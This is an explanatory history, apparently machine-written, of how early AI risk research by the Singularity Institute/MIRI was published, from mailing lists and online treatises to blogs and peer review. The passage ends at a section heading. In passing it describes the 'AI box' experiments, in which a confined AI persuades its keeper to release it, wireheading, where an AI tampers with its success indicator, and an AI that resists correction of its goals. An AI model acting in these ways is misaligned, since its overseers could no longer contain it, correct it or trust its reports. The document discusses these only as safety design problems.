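# How AI risk research was published from 2000 to 2015: Singularity Institute and MIRI reports, rationalist blogs, and the dispute over peer review

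## Who wrote about AI risk between 2000 and 2015, and where it appeared

AI risk research is the study of how advanced artificial intelligence could cause large-scale harm and how people could build it so that it does not. Between 2000 and 2015 a small group did most of this work, and few of its members held university posts. They published on mailing lists, on blogs and in reports issued by their own organisation. Academic papers are normally "refereed" or "peer-reviewed", which means that an editor or conference committee sends them to independent experts, called referees, and publishes them only if the referees judge them good enough. Little of the early writing on AI risk went through this process, and people inside and outside the group disagreed about how much that mattered.

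The main organisation in this history is the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a nonprofit that changed its name to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in January 2013.

### An institute that set out to build an AI

Eliezer Yudkowsky was 20 when he incorporated the Singularity Institute on 27 July 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins, a couple who had made their money in internet business and paid to start the institute. The date comes from Issa Rice's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, which draws on tax filings and archived web pages. The founders used "Singularity" to mean the arrival of minds smarter than human ones. They expected such minds to design still smarter ones. This part of the idea is called the intelligence explosion, the hypothesis that an AI able to improve its own design would quickly become far more capable than humans.

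The institute's first purpose was to build that AI. Its tax return for 2000 gave the aim as "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". "Friendly AI" is Yudkowsky's term for an AI whose goals are beneficial to humans and stay that way as it changes itself. *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status*, Yudkowsky's announcement of April 2001, said the long-term purpose was to "directly implement the Singularity" by designing and teaching a "seed AI", a program that can understand and rewrite itself. A note he added to an earlier manifesto, *The Plan to Singularity*, assigned the job to a private research team and dropped the idea of open-source development. As late as April 2004, the institute described itself as a nonprofit "devoted solely to creating the Singularity", in text reproduced in the blog post *[Prospective] The Singularity Institute* (2004).

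It is less clear how much the founders worried about safety at the start. On its history page, MIRI now says the original goal was to speed up progress towards smarter-than-human AI, and that Yudkowsky discovered the problem of aligning it with human values in 2000–2003. The word "Friendly" in the tax return seems to contradict this, but the return for 2000 was written after that year ended, and by April 2001 Yudkowsky had released a draft of a long treatise on Friendly AI. Most likely, safety entered the plan within months, as a requirement on a machine that the institute still meant to build itself. For that plan, the institute needed programmers and donors more than readers in philosophy departments. In an April 2003 update, Yudkowsky asked for an executive director and bright programmers, and mentioned a book on rationality as a way of attracting them.

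The institute's mission then shifted in stages from building AI to research. In 2007 the institute still spoke of developing "safe, stable, and self-modifying" AI. By 2010 it wanted to develop the theory of such systems and "foster the creation of a research community" around them. The Singularity Institute's *Strategic Plan* (2011) gave the mission as "to ensure that the creation of smarter-than-human intelligence benefits society", and the institute kept this wording when it changed its name. Its tax filing for 2013 lists building an AI only as the last of four activities, to be done "as necessary".

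Tyler Emerson, who came from nonprofit management, became executive director of the Singularity Institute in March 2004. Under him the institute moved from Georgia to the San Francisco Bay Area and started the Singularity Summit, an annual conference for a general audience that first took place at Stanford in May 2006. Michael Vassar took over as president in February 2009. Luke Muehlhauser arrived as an intern in April 2011 and was executive director by November. Nate Soares succeeded him in June 2015, according to *I am Nate Soares, AMA*, which Soares posted on the Effective Altruism Forum that month.

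Muehlhauser's arrival matters most for the question of publication. The institute's 2011 plan, drawn up a few months before he took charge, made "public-facing research" the first priority, partly because the institute expected more of it to improve its credibility and so help it raise money and work with talented researchers. In MIRI's *January 2013 Newsletter* (2013), he reported more peer-reviewed publications in 2012 than in all earlier years combined, though he noted that some of them had slipped to 2013. The 2012 total exceeded the earlier one partly because there had been so few before.

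The name change followed within weeks. Singularity University, a separate organisation, had bought the Summit in December 2012, and the institute had agreed to take a new name to avoid confusion between the two. It chose the name with academics in mind. MIRI (2013) explained that researchers had said they "could feel awkward" working for a body whose name sounded narrow or partisan, and it cited the dull, general names of university centres as its model. It had already passed its rationality training to a new organisation, the Center for Applied Rationality. In MIRI's *Welcome to Intelligence.org* (2013), Muehlhauser described the shift as one from "movement-building" to technical research. In April, after three months of planning and with advice from more than 20 outsiders, MIRI (2013) announced that it would put less effort into public outreach and turn its research to the mathematics of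 Friendly AI.

### The writers and their credentials

Yudkowsky wrote most of the early texts and many of the later ones. He attended neither high school nor university, and Wikipedia's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* describes him as "mostly self-educated". He had no thesis supervisor or department, and no hiring committee would judge him by his papers. His income came from the institute, which relied on donors. Brandon Reinhart (2011), in *SIAI—An Examination*, reviewed the tax filings as a prospective donor and found that the institute had paid Yudkowsky through research grants from 2002 to 2005 and a salary after that. He also found that three donors, including the investor Peter Thiel, gave $323,000 in 2007, most of that year's public support.

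Ben Goertzel, the Singularity Institute's director of research from September 2007, had a doctorate in mathematics, but most of the other writers were young and either early in a career or outside one. In 2009 the institute started a Visiting Fellows programme for undergraduates and graduate students, and its staff and fellows began to appear at academic meetings. Reinhart lists papers that Carl Shulman presented that year at conferences on computing and philosophy in Europe and the Asia-Pacific region, including one with Henrik Jonsson on superintelligence and machine ethics (the academic field that studies how to make machines behave ethically). Anna Salamon gave an invited talk on forecasting at the Santa Fe Institute. The first mathematics workshop, in November 2012, had four participants, none of whom held a faculty post. MIRI (2013) listed them as Yudkowsky, Paul Christiano of UC Berkeley,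 and Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász of Google.

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, started the blog Overcoming Bias in November 2006. Yudkowsky wrote there for more than two years before he set up the community blog LessWrong in February 2009. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher with a doctorate from the London School of Economics, founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford in 2005.

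FHI worked on many of the same questions as the Singularity Institute, and the two were on friendly terms. Bostrom advised the Singularity Institute, and FHI sponsored Overcoming Bias in its early days. But FHI was part of Oxford's philosophy faculty. Most of its researchers had doctorates, and those who hoped for another academic job needed refereed papers to get it. FHI also issued technical reports without outside referees, but unlike the Singularity Institute, it could put a university's name on them. In 2016, the grantmaker Open Philanthropy wrote that MIRI was not part of mainstream academia and that few people clearly had the background to assess its technical work.

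### The mailing lists

Email lists came before blogs, and the oldest relevant one was Extropians, which transhumanists (people who hope to use technology to overcome the limits of human biology) had run since the early 1990s. Hanson, Bostrom and Yudkowsky all posted on it. In March 1999 Yudkowsky started his own list, Singularitarian, for people who wanted to bring the Singularity about. On 1 January 2000 he sent the first version of *The Plan to Singularity* to both lists and to a third list, for transhumanists.

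The SL4 mailing list followed on 6 February 2000. Its name stood for "Shock Level Four", the top of Yudkowsky's scale for ranking ideas about the future by how much they unsettle newcomers. The name discouraged people who wanted to argue about whether superhuman AI was a sensible topic, so members could go straight to the details. The list became the place where the institute announced its papers and subscribers disputed them. In April 2002, for example, Yudkowsky posted a draft paper there on the structure of general intelligence.

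SL4 also carried the "AI box" experiments, in which Yudkowsky played a confined AI and tried to persuade a volunteer to release it. He won the first two, in March and July 2002. The players published the outcomes but kept the conversations private, so readers of the list could not verify the results or see how he had won.

### How refereeing works

The three kinds of academic venue that matter for this story check papers in quite different ways.

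A philosophy journal takes submissions all year, and an author may send a paper to only one journal at a time. The editor rejects many papers without outside advice and sends the rest to one or more specialists, who usually don't know the author's name and remain anonymous to the author. They write reports that recommend accepting, rejecting or revising the paper, which often goes through a second round before the editor decides. The process can take from a few months to more than a year, and the leading journals accept fewer than one paper in ten.

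Computer scientists publish much of their best work at conferences. Authors submit full papers by a fixed deadline, a programme committee of researchers sends each paper to about three reviewers, and the committee accepts or rejects it within a few months, generally with no second round. The conference publishes the accepted papers as its proceedings. Philosophy conferences, by contrast, often choose talks from abstracts, so a place on the programme is weak evidence that anyone checked the full argument. This applies to some degree to the 2009 talks by the institute's staff and fellows.

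An edited volume is a book of chapters by different authors. Its editors agree on a plan with a publisher, who may ask a few academics about the proposal, and then invite people to contribute. The editors comment on the chapters, and some also send them to outside referees. Editors reject chapters less often than journals reject papers, because they asked for the chapters and would have gaps in the book without them. Yudkowsky's two chapters in *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), which Bostrom edited with the astronomer Milan Ćirković, came about this way.

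Peer review adds the opinion of someone the author did not choose, but it does not guarantee that a paper is right. Referees are mostly unpaid, may spend only a few hours on a paper, and seldom check every step of a long proof.

### The channels, from least to most outside checking

By that standard, the places where work on AI risk appeared run roughly in this order:

1. **Mailing list.** Subscribers post what they like, and other subscribers reply.
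2. **Blog.** The owner decides who may post. Objections come afterwards, in the comments, from a wider public.
3. **Self-published treatise.** The author puts a long document on a website, perhaps after showing people a draft. Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, followed this pattern: version 0.9 came out in April and version 1.0 in June, with the Singularity Institute as publisher.
4. **Technical report.** An organisation issues a paper under its own name. Colleagues have usually read it, but no outside referee has.
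5. **Book chapter.** Editors from outside the author's organisation read it, sometimes with referees.
6. **Workshop.** Organisers of a small academic meeting, often one attached to a larger conference, give short papers a light review.
7. **Conference.** A programme committee reviews full papers and rejects most of them.
8. **Journal.** Referees report at length and can demand changes before they agree to publication.

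A preprint is a paper that its author makes public before a journal or conference accepts it, if one ever does. Until then, it has the same standing as a technical report. "Workshop" also refers here to MIRI's own working sessions, which lasted about a week and brought together a few invited people. These had no submissions or referees, and their results usually came out first as technical reports.

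The first four channels have no outside check before publication, so their order reflects only how much care an author or a colleague is likely to have taken. The order of the higher channels isn't fixed either, since a strong computer science conference is harder to get into than a weak journal. The list also leaves out scrutiny after publication, although a blog post that draws a hundred hostile comments may have been examined more closely than a journal article that nobody reads.

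In its 2011 plan, the institute named six "foundational publications" among its achievements. One, a chapter by Yudkowsky in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, came from an outside publisher. The other five were treatises, reports or preprints, including *Creating Friendly AI* and *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI should act on what people would want if they knew more and thought better.

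### Three phases

The main channel changed twice over the fifteen years, and the intended reader changed with it.

| Phase | Main channel | Intended reader |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Treatises, 2000–2004 | Long documents on the institute's website, announced on SL4 | Transhumanists, possible programmers and donors, other AI projects |
| Blogs and chapters, 2005–2012 | Overcoming Bias and LessWrong; chapters in edited volumes | Educated general readers and possible recruits; for the chapters, academics |
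| Mathematical reports, 2013–2015 | MIRI technical reports and preprints, some of which went on to refereed venues | Mathematicians and computer scientists |

The boundaries between these phases are loose. Yudkowsky wrote his two chapters in 2005, before Overcoming Bias existed, and the institute was publishing technical reports well before 2013. The middle phase produced by far the most text, chiefly the Sequences, Yudkowsky's linked essays on reasoning and AI, most of which he posted between 2006 and 2009. The last phase began with hopes that academics would respond quickly. In *Greetings from The Executive Director*, a 2013 newsletter, Muehlhauser wrote that mathematics got their attention much faster than philosophy or forecasting did. He cited Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medal-winning mathematician, who had commented on an online draft of MIRI's first result within hours of its release,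 before any referee had seen it.

Defenders of the institute's way of publishing argued that open debate among people who knew the problem tested ideas faster than academic peer review, and at least as well. Critics, several of whom shared the institute's worries about AI, said that without peer-reviewed papers, outsiders had little reason to trust the work and academics had little reason to read it.

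## Publishing complete treatises online, 2001 to 2004

Yudkowsky released his early theories of AI much as programmers release software. He posted a whole document on a website with a version number, asked people on mailing lists for comments, and posted a new version when he had additions or had changed his mind. He thought his readers could judge the work. In April 2001 he wrote to a journalist that for credentials he relied on "people looking at my present-day work and seeing that it is good". The letter survives because Leitl (2001) forwarded it to a mailing list in *More on Singularity and group releases Friendly AI guidelines*.

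Eliezer Yudkowsky published most of his long texts from these years online as complete treatises. The main exception, "Levels of Organization in General Intelligence", became a book chapter.

### Early drafts, and a plan that dated quickly

The first of the treatises was *Coding a Transhuman AI*, on how to build a seed AI. Yudkowsky (1998) announced it on 7 September 1998 in *SITE: Coding A Transhuman AI*, when it was about half complete at 210 kilobytes (roughly 210,000 characters, including web formatting). It began as a reply to the transhumanist philosopher Max More, who had questioned whether human-level AI would lead to more capable AI, but Yudkowsky decided that his answer needed its own page. He posted it unfinished so that people could use it in a debate, the Singularity Colloquium, and promised to announce the completed version later.

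Yudkowsky (1998) also built on the half-finished treatise straight away, citing it in *Singularity Analysis* as the basis for his "educated guesses" about life after the Singularity. Anyone could copy or mirror the *Singularity Analysis* page if they kept the text whole, marked their changes and linked to the original.

Version 2.0a of *Coding a Transhuman AI* appeared on 18 May 2000. At 180K it was shorter than the incomplete first version, so it was probably a fresh start. Yudkowsky (2000), in *SITE: Coding a Transhuman AI 2.0a*, told subscribers that "the theory of general intelligence has arrived" and asked them to tell their friends. He was more modest in *Coding a Transhuman AI 2.0a published*, a notice on the website of the Foresight Institute, which promotes nanotechnology (building machines molecule by molecule). There he offered the paper for review and expected to extend it a good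 deal.

*The Plan to Singularity*, from January 2000, set out Yudkowsky's strategy for building a seed AI by 2010, and preferably by 2005. He feared that weapons based on nanotechnology would otherwise come first and could destroy humanity. He thought a mind was too complex for any one project to afford, so volunteers would write the core of the AI as open-source software, as they had written the operating system Linux. Companies would pay for further work because the AI could help their programmers find bugs, and a nonprofit would fund the first prototype and the final push. Yudkowsky believed that publishing the plan would turn out better than not publishing it, but he did not guarantee that it was perfect or claim any authority for it.

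Yudkowsky's plan lasted eight months before he marked large parts of it obsolete on 1 September 2000, five weeks after incorporating the Singularity Institute, according to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. His work on version 2 of *Coding a Transhuman AI* had persuaded him that a small private team might manage with far fewer resources. He left the old text online as a fallback plan, with a warning at the top and reminders further down. The text had reached version 1.0.10 by April 2001.

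### *Creating Friendly AI* and its version log

In September 2000 Yudkowsky paused work on *Coding a Transhuman AI* to write what he expected to be a small companion paper about an AI's goals, which took him eight months. *"Friendly AI" appears at last!* (Yudkowsky 2001) announced it on 18 April. It was 740K long, compared with 360K for all the rest of *Coding a Transhuman AI*. He described this as an "open commentary" version for "the academic and futurist communities" and said the official launch would come later. He asked people to check the list of frequently asked questions before writing in, because he had already heard many of the objections.

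Yudkowsky kept a version log and included it at the end of the treatise. Its main entries, all from 2001, are listed below.

| Date | Version | Size | What changed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 16 January | 0.2 | 187K | Draft goes online, with no link from the institute's website |
| 14 February | 0.3 | 363K | Much new material, still without a link |
| 21 March | 0.4 | 437K | The part on self-improving AIs is complete |
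| 18 April | 0.9 | 748K | Open for comment; the copyright line changes from Yudkowsky to the Singularity Institute |
| 18 May | 0.9.02 | 782K | The work separates from *Coding a Transhuman AI*, whose other half becomes *General Intelligence and Seed AI* |
| 12 June | 0.9.05 | 909K | New material on several parts of the goal system |
| 15 June | 1.0 | 909K | Formal launch |

The text grew by about a fifth in the eight weeks between the call for comments and the launch. It is hard to tell how much of that came from readers. Yudkowsky mentions their suggestions once in his log, on 24 April, when he made some "minor suggested bugfixes". In the other entries, he seems to be expanding and rearranging his own work. Readers may have had more influence than the log shows, since it doesn't record where ideas came from, and the questions in the FAQ had come up on mailing lists over several years. But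 in no entry does he withdraw or rebuild an argument because someone objected to it, as a strict referee can force an author to do.

Version 1.0 opens with two endorsements. Ben Goertzel, then chief technology officer of the AI company Webmind, called it "the most intelligent writing about AI that I've read in many years". K. Eric Drexler, chairman of the Foresight Institute and author of a well-known book on nanotechnology, credited the Singularity Institute with starting to fill one of the largest gaps in the picture of humanity's future. Both men had doctorates and could follow the subject, but they were also close to Yudkowsky, the author. Goertzel later became the institute's director of research, and Yudkowsky had signed his May 2000 announcement as a senior associate of the Foresight Institute. Because authors choose which praise to print, the endorsements don't show whether either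 man had doubts.

The institute released the *SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* on the same day as version 1.0 of *Creating Friendly AI*. The guidelines gave recommendations for developing Friendly AI, including design features that a project might soon need to build in so that later safeguards could be added. For the background and reasoning, readers had to consult *Creating Friendly AI*, which runs to 278 pages in MIRI's typeset edition.

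### How the goal system was meant to work

Yudkowsky split the problem of Friendly AI into three parts: "content", getting the AI to make particular decisions correctly; "acquisition", enabling it to learn what is right; and "structure", making it want to learn. He thought people spent far too much time on content, because moral questions are fun to argue about. No other branch of AI would solve structure for him. Structure also mattered most in practice, because he was nearly certain that the programmers would make mistakes and wanted an AI that could recover from them.

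Yudkowsky was cautious in the way a bridge engineer is, who plans for ten times the expected traffic, whereas a cautious forecast of toll income might assume half of it. He assumed an AI that might go from human level to superintelligence in weeks or hours, that could hide its thoughts, and whose makers had made basic errors in philosophy. He thought a very fast rise was the most likely outcome, but the design was supposed to hold up even if he was wrong about that.

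#### Supergoals and subgoals

A supergoal is something the AI values for itself. A subgoal has value only because the AI predicts that it will lead to a supergoal, as getting into the car has value for someone who wants to drive to work. In Yudkowsky's example, an AI rates the outcome of doing A at 23.75 and the outcome of not doing A at 8.94. The difference, 14.81, is the value that A passes back to anything that helps bring it about. If event E has an 83% chance of leading to A, then E is worth 0.83 × 14.81, or 12.29. If the AI then finds that one result of A is less valuable than it thought and lowers its rating of A to 19, the difference shrinks to 10.06. E is then worth 8.35, even though it is still just as likely to lead to A.

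A summary of the treatise on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI alignment research, describes the "cleanly causal" system that Yudkowsky preferred. In this system, Friendliness is the only supergoal, and the AI wants everything else, including its own improvement, only because it predicts that these things will lead to Friendliness. Such an AI would protect itself only as long as it expected its survival to help people. Yudkowsky argued that selfishness and the urge to hit back are products of human evolution, and that an AI would not have them unless someone put them in.

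Sometimes the programmers will know that a behaviour matters before the AI can see why. They then "affirm" the link between the behaviour and Friendliness, and the AI acts on their word. Once the AI has enough evidence of its own, it no longer needs the affirmation and holds the link as an ordinary belief.

#### Injunctions

A system that recalculates everything is vulnerable because its calculations may be wrong. Yudkowsky's remedy was the injunction, a rule that the AI follows even when its current picture of the world suggests that the rule is pointless. His example is a traveller who always leaves for the airport 30 minutes early. This wastes half an hour on most days, but the traveller can't foresee every cause of delay, such as a twisted ankle in the terminal, and arriving late would mean the much greater loss of the ticket and perhaps the point of the trip. Following the rule every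 time works better on average than deciding separately for each trip. The injunction is therefore still a subgoal, because its value comes from its results over many cases.

He wanted programmers to install ethical injunctions in an AI long before it was capable enough to need them, so that it would avoid anything that looked even slightly harmful. He was less sure that human reasons for keeping rules would apply to an AI. A person who swears an unconditional oath may gain resolve from knowing there is no way out, but this may not be true of an AI.

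#### Wireheading

The term "wireheading" comes from Larry Niven's science fiction, in which people run electrodes into the pleasure centres of their brains. Yudkowsky used it for an AI that pursues the indicator of success instead of success itself. If the AI keeps a number that goes up whenever it helps someone, it may find it easier to change the number than to help. This had already happened on a small scale in Eurisko, a program that the computer scientist Douglas Lenat wrote around 1980 to discover new rules of thumb. Part of the program could assign value to itself. A cleanly causal AI should have no reason to do this, because raising the number does not bring the supergoal any closer, but a design mistake could make the number itself the supergoal.

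#### A mistaken instruction as evidence

Yudkowsky's central idea in the treatise was that an AI should treat its supergoals as hypotheses, each with a probability attached, and treat a programmer's statements as evidence about what the right goal is. He called this "external reference semantics" because the goal refers to something outside the AI that the AI may be wrong about. If the AI instead took the programmers' words as correct by definition, any later change to those words would conflict with its goals, and it would have a reason to resist the change.

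In a hypothetical example, programmers want a medical AI to prevent pain that people have not agreed to, but one of them carelessly types "Prevent pain". An AI that treats the sentence as a definition will stop a patient from having an injection she asked for. It will also resist the programmer's attempt to add the missing words, because a version that allows injections would prevent less pain.

An AI built on Yudkowsky's plan starts with two hypotheses about its goal, to prevent all pain or to prevent only unwanted pain, and gives each a 50% chance. It estimates that a programmer who meant all pain would type "Prevent pain" 90% of the time, and that one who meant unwanted pain would type it 30% of the time, because people leave out qualifications. When the programmer types "Prevent pain", the AI applies Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability given new evidence, and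 raises the chance of "all pain" to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.3), or 75%.

The AI now leans towards the wrong goal, but because it is unsure, it has a reason to check before interfering when the patient asks for her injection. The programmer replies, "Let her have it, she asked for it." Someone who meant all pain would say this perhaps one time in twenty, and someone who meant unwanted pain nineteen times in twenty. The odds in favour of "all pain" therefore drop from 3:1 to 3:19, a probability of about 14%. The AI has moved most of the way to the goal the programmer had in mind. It had no motive to resist the correction, because the correction helped it learn what it was trying to do.

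The result depends on the AI's estimate of how often programmers leave words out. If the AI assumed they never do, the first sentence would raise the probability of "all pain" to 100%, and no later reply could lower it. The programmers have to supply that estimate, at least at first, and they may get it wrong too.

The Alignment Forum's summary describes two more layers that Yudkowsky added to address this difficulty. In the first, the AI looks for "shapers", his term for the causes behind what the programmers say. In the example, it would work out that the programmer cares about consent, apply that to cases nobody has mentioned, and notice when an instruction goes against it. The second layer, "causal validity semantics", is meant to catch errors in the way the AI got its goals, including errors in the idea of shapers. In the simplest training case, a programmer corrects his own spelling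 mistake, and the AI can learn from this that some of its input came from a slip rather than an intention.

These features were to arrive in stages. The AI would need to hold its supergoals as hypotheses by the time it could resist changes to them, and it would need the deeper layers before its abilities could rise rapidly. The programmers might also ask it to hold back for a while so they could catch up.

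The institute had nothing to test these ideas on, because in 2001 it had not written any code. An AI that is uncertain about its goals would have a clear reason to accept correction. The later layers require much more, since the AI has to find faults in its own foundations using reasoning that rests on them. It is also harder to say what would count as success.

### The press and the mailing list, April 2001

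*Wired* covered the open-comment version on 19 April, the day after the announcement, in an article by Declan McCullagh titled "Making HAL Your Pal", a reference to the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Yudkowsky wrote to McCullagh the same day, in the letter that Leitl passed on. He liked the title and the summary, but thought there was too much about his own life. He did not object to a dismissive quotation from an AI researcher, but he wished that McCullagh had described at least one idea, such as supergoals with probabilities, so that readers who knew some cognitive science could judge whether it was interesting.

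He had asked people to judge the work by its content, but McCullagh, the first journalist to cover it, wrote mostly about its author. McCullagh had a day or so to read a 740K text on a subject that few people knew. He had no referees' verdict on the ideas to report, so he relied on the author's story and other people's opinions.

Programmers on the mailing list asked for working software. Leitl sided with an anonymous critic who had called the project worthless speculation and wanted to hear about it only when there was running code. Tymes (2001), in *Re: Making HAL Your Pal*, agreed, and said he had once offered to help implement part of the plan. He did not object to publishing theory. Arctic Fox (2001), in another *Re: Making HAL Your Pal*, quoted him arguing that anyone who wants to build a complex system must first publish notes detailed enough for someone else to build it. The treatise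 was too vague to meet that standard.

In his letter, Yudkowsky answered the demand for code by saying that the institute was still begging for the money to start writing it, and that donors needed some way to tell that it deserved their money. The argument has some merit, because a working demo would have shown that he could program but could not have tested his claims about self-improving AIs, which did not yet exist. In *Re: Making HAL Your Pal*, Yudkowsky (2001) told a subscriber who doubted his planned programming language, Flare, that without a complete document he could only make small statements and hope people would assume they were not stupid. He was happy to take questions on Friendly AI because he had already written up that vision.

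### *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, 2004

*Creating Friendly AI* dealt mostly with structure. For content, Yudkowsky had assumed that the AI would respect what individuals want and would not hurt or change anyone against their will. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004), a 37-page essay, replaced that part of the theory.

The essay starts from a man called Fred who must choose between two boxes, one of which holds a diamond. Fred asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is there, but it is in box B. His decision is A. His "volition", in Yudkowsky's sense, is B, because he would have asked for B if he had known the facts. Handing him A because he said so would not be helping him. The proposal is that the first superintelligent AI should work out the volition of humankind as a whole in this way and act on it. Four conditions define what "volition" means when the question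 is harder than which box to take:

- **People knew more.** The AI corrects their mistakes of fact, as with Fred's boxes.
- **They thought faster.** It works out what they would prefer after more time, or with a better mind.
- **They were more the people they wished they were.** If Fred wants to kill someone out of hatred but believes that hatred never justifies killing, the AI leaves out the wish to kill.
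- **They had grown up farther together.** It includes the effect people would have on one another through argument and example.

The AI acts only where people's extrapolated wishes agree. Yudkowsky weighed wishes by strength and clarity as well as by number, so a strong, settled wish of 10% of people could outweigh a weak, confused wish of 60%. Three measures limit how far the AI may go. "Spread" is how unpredictable a person's extrapolated wish is, "muddle" is how far it contradicts itself, and "distance" is how hard it would be to explain to the person as they are now. All three weaken a call for action much more than they weaken a warning. If humanity's wishes turned out to be too chaotic to extrapolate, the AI should stop and call a programmer, or shut down safely.

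Yudkowsky saw this as a starting procedure. It would first be used to work out what people want a superintelligence to do, and the answer might be to replace the procedure with something quite different. He gave the same reply to readers who wanted the AI to follow each person's wishes separately. A collective procedure can lead to handing everything over to individuals, but an individual one cannot change the rules between people, so any mistake in those rules would be permanent.

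To argue that the proposal was fair, he imagined al-Qaeda programmers who were building a superintelligence and feared getting it wrong, and asked what advice he would give them. They would not adopt his values, so the advice had to be acceptable to people with different morals. He would tell them not to trust their present selves, to work out what they would want if they were wiser, and to include everyone. He then tried to follow this advice himself. The argument works only for people who already doubt their own judgement, as he partly admitted by making the imagined programmers unusually cautious.

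A reader named Christian Rovner raised the objection that Yudkowsky found hardest to answer, which was that under this plan a majority could override rights that no majority should be able to override. Yudkowsky agreed that this could happen. If 80% of humanity were still selfish after extrapolation, they might vote to exclude the other 20%. But he thought that if he wrote down ten rights himself, he would get at least three wrong, and that writing in any rights at all would mean the programmers were taking over the world. His safeguard was a "Last Judge", a person who could look at the predicted outcome and only approve or reject it. The programmers could switch the system off but not steer it. Elsewhere in the essay, Yudkowsky conceded that handing the decision to humanity is still a decision by the programmers. This weakens his case against adding a few rights, because the programmers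 shape the outcome either way and the dispute is about how much.

Yudkowsky left much of the proposal open. He wrote that the AI would do "something complicated" with its knowledge of Fred's brain to produce Fred's volition, and he warned that the essay did not cover the technical side. He called spread, muddle and distance ad hoc and expected to replace them. He gave no figure for how much agreement was enough and no rule for how far to extrapolate, and he was unsure whether a Last Judge was necessary or how to appoint one safely. Readers often asked whether a sufficiently detailed model of a person would itself be a person whom the AI could harm. He suggested that less detailed models might suffice, admitted that they might distort the answer, and told readers to ask again in a year.

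Part of the essay was out of date before he finished it. An early section set out rules for how much agreement the AI would need before it acted. His thinking changed within two days, and a few pages later he wrote that he had been confusing two different purposes. He now treated most of the rules as guesses about what a later system might look like. He added that nothing he had tried to write in the previous three years still matched his views by the time he published it, and said he might drop the whole idea in 2005.

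He also tried to control the discussion by setting a price for speculating on SL4 about what the AI would decide, which he considered fun but useless. The fees, payable to the Singularity Institute, were $10 for 48 hours of argument, $50 for a month, $200 for a year, or $1,000 for a permanent pass. Pointing out problems and discussing technical questions stayed free, but he decided what counted as speculation and promised to bill anyone who presented it as a problem.

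### What revision gained and lost

Version 1.0 of *Creating Friendly AI* came out 58 days after the first call for comments, when a philosophy journal might still have been looking for referees. No journal would have printed all of it. Publishing online also let Yudkowsky put corrections where readers would see them. After September 2000, *The Plan to Singularity* carried a warning that much of it no longer held, whereas an outdated journal article in a library stays as it was printed. The 2004 essay included readers' objections, some with the readers' names, along with the author's answers, which journals seldom offer.

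The changes mainly caused problems for people who wanted to cite or criticise the work. In April 2001 the section on errors in how an AI gets its goals was 4.3.3.3, "Causal rewrite semantics". By June it was 5.6.2, "Causal validity semantics", in a work with a different title. MIRI's copy of version 1.0, the fixed edition, is dated 15 June 2001, but its reference list includes an article from 2002 and a web page accessed in November 2012. These are probably harmless tidying by later editors, but the title page doesn't show what else they may have changed.

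Yudkowsky was also hard to criticise because he kept changing his position. Anyone who wrote a careful reply to the 2004 rules about agreement would have been attacking rules he had already demoted in the same essay. He deliberately left both versions in to show that he was still working on the problem, though a referee would probably have made him pick one.

A referee might also have told Yudkowsky the standard names for his ideas. In 2004 he wrote that when he was about 20 he had known the mathematics but not those names, and had made up "silly names" of his own. He later described the problem as building a "correctable utility function", a set of goals that people can fix and that stays fixable while the AI rewrites itself. Anyone trained in decision theory could have followed that description in 2001, but the treatise used terms like "shaper/anchor semantics" and had a glossary of more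 than 40 pages. Of the 20 works in its reference list, six are fiction and one comes from an AI journal. Subscribers who had followed the drafts for years could understand the terminology, and they were the people most likely to send comments.

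## Writing for the public on Overcoming Bias and LessWrong

By 2003 Yudkowsky had published hundreds of pages on Friendly AI but still had no research team. To attract talent, he proposed a book that April about rationality, the skill of forming accurate beliefs and making good decisions.

Yudkowsky said in 2011 that he had tried for several years to get other people involved, then decided to start again from the basics. One of these was scope insensitivity, the tendency to give about as much to save 2,000 birds as to save 200,000. He thought donors who didn't know about this tendency would choose a more touching charity over AI research, however much more good the research might do.

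The book took far longer than Yudkowsky expected. Meanwhile, he published long essays on his website, including *An Intuitive Explanation of Bayesian Reasoning* (2003) and *A Technical Explanation of Technical Explanation* (2005). In November 2006, Hanson opened Overcoming Bias, a blog about errors in human judgement, and Yudkowsky became one of its main writers.

### A post a day

In August 2007 Yudkowsky decided to post every day, and that September he explained why in *Why I'm Blooking* (Yudkowsky 2007). A "blook" is a book made from blog posts. A paper took him four months of full-time work because he kept rereading and polishing it, yet he could write emails about as fast as he could type. A daily deadline made him publish after one to three hours and move on. The posts would also give him raw material for the book, and he would collect comments on that material.

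His first reason for blogging was therefore that he could finish posts but had trouble finishing papers, which had little to do with the merits of journals. He even wondered whether he might become a respectable academic if he could write faster.

Some readers learned what he hoped to teach. One commented that he used to think he understood gravity because he could call it the curvature of space-time. The posts had made him see that he couldn't predict anything with that phrase, and he had bought two physics textbooks. Another reader doubted that blog posts would make a good book and cited the economist Tyler Cowen's latest book, which the reader called "by far his worst".

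Yudkowsky laid out the rest of his plan in March 2008, in *Penguicon & Blook* (Yudkowsky 2008). He would finish the long series on rationality, perhaps write another on transhumanism by August, and gather the posts into e-books of about 50 pages. A 500-page hardback would follow, and finally a short popular book, for which he wanted an agent who believed it could be a *New York Times* bestseller.

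A reader named Tom McCabe asked what the book would achieve, since most buyers would either know the blog already or never help with AI. Yudkowsky replied that he had an "obvious ulterior motive". He said that seven years after publication he could hire researchers who had read the popular book as graduate students, gone on to the long one, and then worked through a few dozen mathematics books. Hedge-fund traders who had read the book as undergraduates would fund these researchers. He added that most of the institute's new people still came because of things he had written ten years earlier, which he now thought were garbage.

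McCabe called this a legitimate strategy but expected it to reach very few of the right people. Many physicists had read Richard Feynman's published lectures, but he doubted that there would be many fewer physicists if Feynman had never lived. Yudkowsky's older writings had also been about transhumanism, which gave readers a reason to stay involved that a book about clear thinking might not. Another reader replied that *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, a difficult book, had drawn many excellent students to its author, Douglas Hofstadter. McCabe was probably right about the proportions, but Yudkowsky needed only a handful of researchers. By the summer of 2009, the institute had 15 blog readers working together in a house in Santa Clara, according to *Call for new SIAI Visiting Fellows* (Salamon, 2009).

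### How a sequence works

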